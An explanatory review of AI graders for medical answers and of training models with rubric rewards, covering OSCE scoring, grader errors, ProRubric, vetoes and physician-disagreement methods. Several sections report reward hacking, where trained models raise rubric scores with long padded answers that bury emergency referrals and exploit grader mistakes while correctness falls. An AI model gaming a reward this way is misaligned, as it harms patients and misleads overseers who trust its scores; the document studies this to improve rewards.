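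GPT-4.1's results were also fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran it again on another day, it gave the same result for 87% of the pairs, and its overall discrimination barely changed.

The researchers next added each type of error as a grading criterion. GPT-4.1 then flagged 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence, but only 30.8% of those with wrong doses and 16.7% of those with wrong thresholds. The 90.6% figure was misleading. When the researchers replaced invented studies with real ones published after 2024, the grader still labeled 29 of 30 as invented, sometimes on the ground that their dates were in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real older studies.

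Web search can compensate for the limits of the grader's memory. Farrow and colleagues also tested a search-based system on 380 pairs of answers that had tied under the rubric. GPT-4.1 broke each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each one and judged whether the results supported it. The system extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It caught about 83% of wrong doses and 61% of wrong thresholds.

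The same system flagged 55.3% of the originals, a figure that Farrow and colleagues describe in two ways. In their main text, it is the share of original answers flagged for an unsupported claim. With some 32 claims in each answer, one flag would not be surprising. In the caption to their results, it is how often the system flagged the original version of the altered claim. If so, the system flagged more than half of these claims before anyone had altered them. Some of the flags may have been right, since nobody had verified the originals. Until someone does, search can be used to direct a physician to claims worth reading, but not to determine which answer deserves the higher score.

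### AI scoring in OSCEs

In OSCEs, AI graders have so far been most clearly useful for marking the notes that students write after seeing a simulated patient. Stadler and colleagues cite two studies of this use. Runyon reported in 2025 that GPT-4o and Claude could score notes as accurately as people when the prompts and rubric were carefully written. Jamieson and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI scoring was about as reliable as faculty scoring and much faster.

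These results do not justify replacing the examiner who watches the encounter, because a student's note can make a badly performed examination look careful or omit a question that the student asked well.

A sound trial would have several examiners score each performance independently, then compare the AI grader's scores with each examiner's. A single consensus score, like the one in the Charité study, doesn't show how much the examiners differed. The trial should also report passes and failures, since a grader can rank students well but still score them one point too low, which can fail students who should pass when the pass mark is fixed.

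Using one AI grader throughout an OSCE would also remove the protection students get from having a different examiner at each station. A grader that scored a certain style too low would do so at every station, so adding stations would not average out the error.

### Where an AI grader can replace a physician

The evidence best supports using AI graders to check whether an answer contains a specified fact, diagnosis or action. On these checks, physicians agree well with each other, and the better graders match them. But a developer should test the grader on each criterion, because averages hid failures in both the Charité and psychosis studies. Students can also use AI scores for practice, where a wrong score does little harm and a teacher can correct it.

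AI juries are reasonable for ranking models that differ widely, especially if the graders and the ranked models come from different companies. They are less suitable for separating close competitors, because a ten-point preference like the one Afrasyab estimated for GPT-5.5 could determine which model ranks higher.

An AI grader should not be the only examiner in a pass/fail decision, and a high rubric score is not evidence that an answer is free of dangerous errors. A developer who needs that assurance has to check for the errors directly, for example by having software compare every dose with a drug reference and send mismatches to a physician. These checks matter even more in training, because if an answer with 50 mg of warfarin earns the same reward as one with the correct 5 mg, training on that reward will not make the correct dose more likely.

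## What happens when a model is trained to maximise a rubric score?

Developers can use a rubric score to train a model as well as to test it. Rubrics suit open-ended medical questions, which rarely have an answer that software can check, and the criteria show what the model is rewarded for. But training also reinforces answers that score highly for the wrong reasons. This can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. In two studies from 2026, medical models earned higher rubric scores while other measures of their answers got worse.

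### From criteria to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the standard method. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labels them by importance. An AI grader marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is a weighted average of the marks:

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

In their experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about common mistakes had a weight of 0.9 and were worded positively, for example "avoids misinformation", so an answer earned credit by not making the mistake. Other developers use HealthBench's formula, which gives mistakes negative weights, and raise any negative score to zero.

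Suppose a new rubric for the question from the confused 81-year-old man's family gives 5 points for sending him to hospital at once, which is critical. It gives 2 points for each of ten minor items, such as asking about his other medicines, suggesting a walking frame and telling the family to remove loose rugs. Two answers would score as follows:

hospital advice and three minor items: (5 + 3 × 2) / 25 = 0.44

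ten minor items and no hospital advice: (10 × 2) / 25 = 0.80

The dangerous answer wins easily, much as a thorough student can outscore an expert on some OSCE checklists.

Training then compares answers to the same question. Gunjal and colleagues used a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and had the model write a set of 16 answers to each question. The algorithm calculates how far each answer is above or below the average for its set:

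advantage = (reward − set average) / standard deviation of the set

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a set contained only the two answers above, the dangerous one would have an advantage of +0.71 and the safer one −0.71. Rewards of 0.45 and 0.44 would give the same advantages because the formula divides by the standard deviation, so with two answers only their order matters. In larger sets, the gaps between rewards also matter, but only relative to one another. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

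### Who writes the criteria

Physicians can't write criteria for tens of thousands of training questions, so language models usually draft them. Gunjal and colleagues based the drafts on a reference answer. Models trained with these drafts scored 35.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, compared with 34.8% for models trained with physicians' criteria and 32.0% for those trained with drafts made without a reference answer. In these runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. The results suggest that drafts can replace physicians' criteria where good reference answers exist. But the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the main evaluations, so part of the gain may come from answers that exploit its mistakes.

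*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based its rubrics on physicians' preferences. For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians chose between two answers. They were unanimous on only 55.2% of the questions (kappa 0.47), and the majority decided the rest. GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to fit the preferred answer, one physician suggested corrections and another checked them. The two physicians agreed on 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round and on all of them by the third.

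Lyu and colleagues report that the physicians' work took 632 hours, or about five and a half minutes per question, so the physicians can't have examined many drafts at length. In almost half the cases, the criteria justify a choice that one of the three physicians rejected. The team condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write criteria for another 16,872 questions.

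In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used agreement between models to choose criteria. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth model kept at most ten that all three supported. Two medical experts reviewed criteria for only 17 questions, without knowing where the criteria came from. Each expert rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of criteria from a single model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule discards a useful criterion if only one or two models propose it, and that it does not catch a mistake that all three share.

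Zhu and colleagues also replaced met-or-not marking with +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. With the same criteria, this raised the average score on six medical benchmarks from 49.3 to 51.5, though each version was trained only once. Met-or-not marking had produced higher training rewards but worse benchmark results, which they consider consistent with reward hacking. The higher rewards are weak evidence of this, because the same answer can never earn more under the new marks than under the old ones. The new marks still let correct content make up for errors. For example, two correct items and one wrong one average 1/3, the same as one correct item and two omissions.

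*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) based its criteria on the care that real hospital patients received. The researchers split each patient's record at some point during the admission. A language model was given both parts, wrote a question about the decision at that point and drew up criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points, from the care that followed. The model in training was given only the earlier part. This ties the reward to real decisions, but the care that a team gave is not necessarily the only good care. The researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, which makes it less likely that the recorded care was bad but doesn't show that the alternatives were worse.

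Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians then reviewed drafts of this kind, each pair on cases from its own field. In a separate blinded comparison, they chose between the trained model's answers and GPT-5's.

| | Surgeons (spine cases) | Family physicians (obesity cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria judged relevant | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| Criteria reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Criteria added, relative to the original number | 2.7% | 0% |
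| Comparisons in which they preferred the trained model to GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

The surgeons rejected about one criterion in six, while the family physicians rejected one in 17 and changed no wording. Because there were so few reviewers and the cases differed, it is unclear whether the obesity drafts were better or the family physicians were less demanding.

In their comments, the two surgeons valued exhaustive answers, and one warned that "missing something is medical negligence". The two family physicians wanted the answer first and thought exhaustive testing unwise when resources are limited. The trained model wrote about 8,300 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, which may explain why only the surgeons clearly preferred it. Rewarding completeness favours the surgeons' view, even if the developer didn't intend to take a side.

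### Errors by the grader

A rubric reward can go wrong because the grader credits criteria that an answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

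Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the newly credited progress was false. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The training reward kept rising with either grader, so it did not show when the model trained with the weak grader began to score lower on HealthBench. On that benchmark, which GPT-4.1 graded separately, the model peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

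The weak grader was worse for training than one would expect from ordinary agreement figures. On answers from older GPT-4 models, its macro-F1 against medical experts was 0.763, compared with 0.802 for the strong grader. A grader's mistakes may be rare on ordinary answers, but training makes the answers that trigger them more common. The strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (0.797 to 0.809), so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes.

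The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size:

| Grader's mistake | Share | Invented example from the head-injury case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion requires warnings about headache and vomiting, and the answer mentions only headache |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer calls head injuries serious, and the grader infers advice to go to hospital |
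| Accepting a related but different point | 29.4% | The answer discusses medicines in general, and the grader credits it with asking about warfarin |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger grader reduces the problem without changing its nature.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to decide, without the panel, when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those same answers were when the rubric was removed. This gap shrank while the panel's scores improved, and it was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in those scores. A developer could track the gap with few resources, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

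### Gaps in the rubric

Even a strong grader can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong grader. The panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

In ratings made without the rubric, on seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become 2.8 times as long.

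One possible explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. The tests with inserted errors showed that rubric writers can't list every way to be wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about correctness or avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

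The 78.4% may overstate the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues told the graders without the rubric to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions penalise what training had encouraged. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors rather than the proportion of claims that were wrong, so a longer answer could score lower even if that proportion was the same. More false claims are still worse for a patient, and all three graders agreed on the direction of the change. But no physician compared the answers, and each setup had only one training run.

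### Minor items in place of the key decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind used in the training reward. "Appropriateness" is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, which the researchers held out of training. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

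In one emergency, the trained model wrote more than 2,000 characters before it advised calling 911. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a mass of text.

To test what affected the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Adding an unnecessary, high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning also shifted the reward by about a point, so the reward barely distinguished these two serious faults from a change in wording.

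AI graders did all the scoring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the main figures, had a macro-F1 of 0.62 against physicians on the consensus criteria, close to the average physician's 0.65. Appropriateness fell under all three graders, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the grader. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training grader.

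### Grouped criteria

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = weight of the groups fully met / weight of all groups

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The researchers compared ProRubric with several other changes to the reward.

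| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, maximum answer length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion on appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
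| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, one criterion on appropriateness added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, or 38%. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered 32%, which is good evidence that the way marks are combined matters. Giving one overall score for the whole rubric, the approach that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did as well as grouping, and neither method rewards each criterion separately.

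The results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave out important faults. The researchers kept the ordinary weighted sum but added one criterion requiring an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This recovered nearly as much as grouping did, and combining it with ProRubric worked better than either alone. The added criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so part of the gain may come from training the model on what it was tested on. Still, filling a gap in the rubric helped even without changing how the scores were combined.

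Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness 11 points below the untrained model's score. That comparison is a little unfair, because the untrained model's cautious answers scored well on appropriateness but met few of the detailed criteria. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so a model can gain by writing more. Answers from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 11,700 for the weighted sum and 3,000 before training.

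The model did better when the researchers trained it to copy existing answers, each chosen from six as the one with the highest rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. The rubrics could therefore help select useful training examples. One likely reason is that choosing among six answers exploits a rubric's faults much less than hundreds of training steps do. However, imitation lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

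### Sums, groups and vetoes

The head-injury example shows why grouping recovers only part of the loss. The grouping that most favours the safer answer puts the hospital criterion with the three minor items that this answer includes.

| Scoring rule | Hospital advice and three minor items | Ten minor items, no hospital advice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Groups most favourable to the safer answer | 0.44 | 0.56 |
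| All criteria in one group | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital advice worth 15 points instead of 5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Weighted sum with a veto | 0.44 | 0 |

Grouping cuts the dangerous answer's lead from 0.36 to 0.12, but no grouping of these criteria can reverse it. The safer answer earns the group with the hospital criterion only if that group contains nothing else except the three minor items the answer also meets. The other seven items are still worth 14 points to the dangerous answer, more than the safer answer's 11. If the group contains any other item, the safer answer loses all credit for the hospital advice. If GRPO compared only these two answers, it would favour the dangerous one as strongly as it would without grouping.

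Tripling the weight of the hospital advice reverses the order, but so narrowly that one more minor item would put the dangerous answer ahead again. Tripling the critical weights also failed in the ProRubric experiment, perhaps because the trained model often included the key advice but buried it, which still earned the credit.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to score well with a fixed template. In the example, the safer answer could score higher only at steps that included the hospital criterion and ignored enough of the minor ones.

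A veto takes the critical error out of the sum, as a critical-error item does in an OSCE. *CARE* (2026) uses vetoes to block known forms of reward hacking, and the same formula works for clinical errors:

reward with veto = reward × 0 if the grader flags a critical error, or × 1 if it does not

If failing to send the man to hospital triggers the veto, the dangerous answer scores zero however many minor items it includes, and the safer answer ranks higher with its unchanged score of 0.44.

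This works only if the grader flags the error often enough. Suppose it flags a share *d* of dangerous answers and never flags a safe one. The dangerous answer then averages 0.80 × (1 − *d*), which is below 0.44 only if *d* is more than 0.45. A competent grader should reach that rate for answers that never mention hospital, but wrong doses are harder to detect. At GPT-4.1's 30.8% detection rate in Farrow and colleagues' tests, an answer with a dangerous dose and a score of 0.80 would still average 0.55.

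False alarms do harm too, because a grader that wrongly vetoed a quarter of the safer answers would lower their average reward to 0.33. Training also favours any wording that avoids the veto, such as a brief mention of hospital at the end of a very long answer. If missing an emergency triggers a veto but an unnecessary referral carries no penalty, a model can keep its reward high by sending everyone to hospital.

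Vetoes can also leave a model with little to learn from. If every answer in a set contains a critical error, all the rewards are zero and so are the advantages. ProRubric reports a similar problem. Putting each whole rubric into a single group gave about two-thirds of the answer sets identical rewards. A developer who uses vetoes for difficult cases may therefore need to include some acceptable answers in training, because the model can't learn to prefer an answer it never produces.

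## How should a reward treat cases with several acceptable answers?

Weighted sums, groups and vetoes work only after someone has decided which answers deserve credit, which is the hard part in a contested case. Suppose 100 physicians read about the 81-year-old man who takes warfarin and has fallen twice. Of these, 60 would continue warfarin, 30 would switch him to a direct oral anticoagulant, 10 would stop anticoagulation and none would replace warfarin with aspirin. To train a model on this case, a developer has to turn those votes into a reward for each answer.

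### From votes to rewards

The table shows the rewards under four simple methods. The second row assumes that discussion brings the whole panel round to continuing warfarin.

| Method | Continue | Switch | Stop | Aspirin | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Continuing, every time |
| Discussion to consensus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whatever the panel settled on, every time |
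| Set of acceptable answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Any of the three plans |
| Credit by share of votes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | Continuing, every time |

A majority label gives switching, which 30 physicians chose, no more reward than aspirin. It also gives the majority answer the same reward whether the vote was 51 to 49 or unanimous, so the model can't learn which cases are contested.

Discussion can correct mistakes, such as overlooking the man's kidney function. But physicians who weigh a stroke and a bleed differently can reach consensus only if some of them give way. The model still learns a single answer, which may be that of the most persistent panellist.

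Rewarding any answer in an acceptable set teaches the model to avoid aspirin without pushing it towards any of the three plans. But the model learns nothing when all its answers are acceptable, because they all earn the same reward. A model that already tells nearly everyone to continue warfarin would keep doing so.

Credit by share of votes favours always giving the most popular answer, as aggregate scoring does in script concordance tests, even though it seems fairer to the minority. Here, always giving the most popular answer earns 0.60 on average, while recommending the three plans in the panel's proportions earns 0.46 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1). Under GRPO, credit by share of votes can also push the model as strongly as a majority label would. If half the answers in a set recommend continuing and half recommend switching, rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 produce the same advantages as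 rewards of 1 and 0.

A fifth method is to train a reward model to predict the whole spread of judgements. This keeps the information that the majority label discards, but GRPO still needs one number for each answer. If the developer uses the predicted share of votes as that number, the method again gives credit by share.

### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

Of these methods, the acceptable set fits a contested case best, provided the developer has a sound way to decide which answers belong in it. The research organisation RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed one such way, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in the 1980s to measure how often doctors overuse and underuse medical procedures. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected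 harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside.

The organisers first review the evidence and write a list of detailed clinical scenarios. Each panellist then privately rates the procedure in every scenario from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms). At a meeting, each panellist receives their own ratings alongside the distribution of everyone's, and the group discusses the scenarios on which they differ. Finally, the panellists rate each scenario again on their own.

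The second round is meant to separate "real" clinical disagreement from "artifactual" disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding. The moderator doesn't press for consensus. If the panellists discover they were picturing different patients, they can split the scenario in two.

The final ratings place each scenario in one of three categories:

- **Appropriate:** the median is 7 to 9, without disagreement.
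- **Uncertain:** the median is 4 to 6, or the panel disagrees, whatever the median.
- **Inappropriate:** the median is 1 to 3, without disagreement.

On a nine-member panel, disagreement means that at least three panellists rate the procedure from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. On a 15-member panel, the minimum is five at each end.

These invented ratings show how nine physicians might classify the options for the man on warfarin:

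| Option | Ratings, lowest to highest | Median | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue warfarin | 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |
| Switch to a direct oral anticoagulant | 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Stop anticoagulation | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 3 | Uncertain |
| Replace warfarin with aspirin | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2 | Inappropriate |

The physicians rate each option separately, so two options can both be appropriate. The 60, 30 and 10 votes recorded only first choices, and a physician who would continue warfarin may still think switching is sound. The median rating for stopping is 3, which would make it inappropriate, but the disagreement rule prevents that classification because three physicians rated it 7 or 8.

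A developer could give appropriate options full credit and inappropriate ones none. Critical errors would still need a separate list and a veto, since not every inappropriate option is dangerous. The uncertain category needs more care because it includes both cases where the panel is split, as it is here, and cases where every panellist chooses 5. A 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. The developer could give credit for stopping anticoagulation only if the answer states what would justify it, such as a high risk of bleeding and a patient who fears a bleed more than a stroke.

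The rule for disagreement has sharp edges, because a rating of 3 counts towards it and a rating of 4 does not. Fitch and colleagues also describe a continuous measure. It takes the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and finds disagreement if that range is wider than:

threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × distance from the middle of the range to 5

In one example, six of 12 panellists rated a procedure from 1 to 3, four rated it 6 and two rated it 7 or 8. This doesn't count as disagreement under the ordinary rule, which requires four ratings at each end of the scale for a panel of that size. It does count under the continuous measure, because the range of 3.7 exceeds the threshold of 3.63.

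### Would another panel agree?

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) had three separate nine-member panels rate the same scenarios for coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart), and another three panels rate scenarios for hysterectomy.

| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa across three panels |
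|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The first row combines very high agreement with a modest kappa. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 90%, which would happen if the panels called only about one scenario in 18 inappropriate. The panels agreed that most scenarios were not inappropriate but agreed much less on which ones were. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the proportion of procedures classified as inappropriate varied by 100%, compared with 20% for necessary procedures. They concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.

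Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reach a more favourable verdict in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, but it also concerns measuring overuse and underuse. A reward scores advice to one patient, which is closer to the use that Shekelle and colleagues warn against. Fitch and colleagues suspect that the method is most reliable where the scientific evidence is solid. If so, the set of acceptable answers will be least stable in contested cases. A developer could have a second panel rate a sample of cases and avoid penalising options that the two panels classify differently.

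Some evidence suggests that panels can make good judgements before trials settle a question. In 1984, a panel rated when carotid endarterectomy (surgery to clear an artery in the neck) was appropriate, with only one randomised trial of the operation available. Fitch and colleagues report that six later trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios, covering about 30% of the operations performed, and refuted none. The trials did not test the other scenarios.

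### Scoring a stated split

A developer can ask the model to estimate what share of physicians would choose each plan, instead of rewarding it for choosing one itself. Rewarding these estimates requires a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probabilities.

The squared-error rule, also known as the Brier score, is the usual choice. Suppose the model states a probability *q* that a physician would continue the man's warfarin. The developer then draws one physician from the panel at random. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if that physician would continue and *q*² if not. Since 60% would continue, the average penalty is:

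0.6 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.4 × *q*² = (*q* − 0.6)² + 0.24

The first term on the right is zero only when *q* is 0.6, so the penalty is lowest when the model states the panel's true split. The remaining 0.24 reflects the physicians' disagreement, and no forecast can reduce it. A model that is certain of the majority answer has an average penalty of 0.40.

The rule also works for all three plans if the developer adds their squared errors. Stating 60%, 30% and 10% gives an average penalty of 0.54, compared with 0.67 for equal thirds and 0.80 for 100% on the physician continuing.

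Some scores that use probabilities lack this property. If the reward were the probability that the model gave to the physician's actual choice, a model that assigned 60% to continuing and 40% to not continuing would average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. A model that assigned 100% to continuing would average 0.60, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

Squared error is also practical because it works with just one vote per case. A single vote is weak evidence of how physicians would divide on that case, but the errors average out across many similar cases. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI graders to compare two answers and state the probability that a person would prefer the second. They trained one version with a squared-error reward on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each, and another to copy the observed vote shares on 5,000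 comparisons with ten votes each.

| Gemma-2-9B as the grader | Mean squared error in the predicted share | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked to reason and state a probability | 0.107 | 79% |
| Untrained, with its probabilities rescaled afterwards | 0.084 | 81% |
| Trained on ten votes per comparison | 0.097 | 83% |
| Trained on one vote per comparison | 0.076 | 87% |

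This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget for physicians would do better to collect one opinion on each of many cases than ten on each of a few. The comparison doesn't prove it, because the two versions also used different training methods. Even the best grader was imprecise. Its mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points, although some of that comes from estimating the true share with only ten votes. The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues had prompted to adopt different personas. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn a simulated population's preferences, but it doesn't test whether the method can learn physicians' preferences.

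### Reward models that represent disagreement

Other researchers have built the spread of judgements into the reward model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that predicts a bell curve of rewards and learns from the share of annotators who preferred each answer. A bell curve can show how much opinions vary but not that they split into two groups. If half of the physicians rated stopping anticoagulation 2 and half rated it 8, the curve would peak at 5, even though no physician gave that rating.

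Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this by adapting the technique behind many image generators. Their model starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a reward for a given answer. Repeating the process gives a sample of rewards, which can cluster around several values. Compared with repeated human ratings, the samples showed more distinct clusters where people disagreed more. Using the model as the training reward also improved the resulting language models. None of this was specific to medicine, and in the main tests they averaged each sample into a single score, which discards the information about disagreement.

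They also tested a more cautious score, which lowers an answer's reward when its predicted ratings vary widely. This improved the reward model's decisions in their tests, but it could favour evasive answers when physicians disagree. Suppose half of the physicians rate a clear recommendation to switch drugs 1.0 and half rate it 0.4, while all of them rate "discuss your options with your doctor" 0.5. The recommendation has the higher mean, 0.7, but its standard deviation is 0.3. If the score is the mean minus one standard deviation, the recommendation gets 0.4 and the evasive answer gets 0.5.

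To find out whether a grader represents disagreement, a developer has to test it against the spread of judgements. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of judgements about the severity of cyberbullying, found that two models with equal accuracy on majority labels can differ greatly in how well they match the spread. It also found that an existing model can report the spread without retraining, which fits Li and colleagues' good result from rescaling. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) recommends two separate measures, because a model can tell which cases divide people more and still underestimate how much they disagree.

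### Rewarding several answers at once

A model can also be rewarded for a list of answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give three different diagnoses for each patient. The reward was the number of diagnoses that appeared in the dataset's list of plausible ones. They compared this model with one trained to give a single diagnosis, which they ran three times to produce a set.

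| Training and prompt | Correct diagnoses per set | Top diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one diagnosis, run three times | 0.62 | 50% |
| Trained for one diagnosis, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% |
| Trained for three diagnoses, asked for three | 0.79 | 42% |

The model trained to give three diagnoses covered more of the possibilities, but its top diagnosis was correct less often than the single-diagnosis model's answer. The second row suggests that the training did not cause this drop, because accuracy fell just as far when the researchers asked the single-diagnosis model for three diagnoses.

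For the man on warfarin, a reward of this kind would favour an answer that sets out continuing, switching and stopping, which is a good start to a discussion with him. But it doesn't penalise bad items, so if a case had only two acceptable plans, the model could add aspirin as a third without losing any reward. Puri and colleagues also trained a version that states its confidence in each diagnosis, with a squared-error penalty. This discourages the model from being confident in a bad item but not from including it, so a dangerous item would still need a veto.

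### AcuityBench and ambiguous cases

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise when physicians disagree about how urgently a person needs care. It uses four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Twenty emergency physicians rated the cases, with five independent ratings per case, and could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible.

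Linzmayer and colleagues sorted the 667 cases that the physicians rated and kept by how much the physicians disagreed. For each case, they squared the number of levels between each pair of physicians' ratings and averaged the results. The 217 cases with an average above 0.75 went into the ambiguous group, and the other 450 went into the consensus group. Another 247 cases that already had suitable labels joined the consensus group, bringing the total across both groups to 914.

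This rule gives more weight to the size of a disagreement than to how many physicians disagree. If three physicians choose "within 24 to 48 hours" and two choose "within weeks", the average is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus. If four choose "within 24 to 48 hours" and one chooses "monitor at home", the average is 1.6 and the case counts as ambiguous, even though the lone physician may have misread it. The physicians had no RAND/UCLA-style discussion round to catch such mistakes, so the ambiguous group may include cases that reflect errors or missing information as well as contested ones.

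Linzmayer and colleagues ran 12 models five times on each ambiguous case and compared their answers with the physicians' ratings. The models' answers would have to move an average of 0.82 to 0.96 levels along the four-level scale to match the physicians' distribution. Some of that gap is sampling noise. If physicians' opinions were spread evenly over the four levels, two random groups of five physicians would differ by about 0.66 levels.

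The models' overconfidence is clearer. When the researchers pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than half of them fell on a single level in 91% of the ambiguous cases. The physicians' ratings were similarly concentrated in only 8%. The pooled answers also leaned about a third of a level towards more urgent care.

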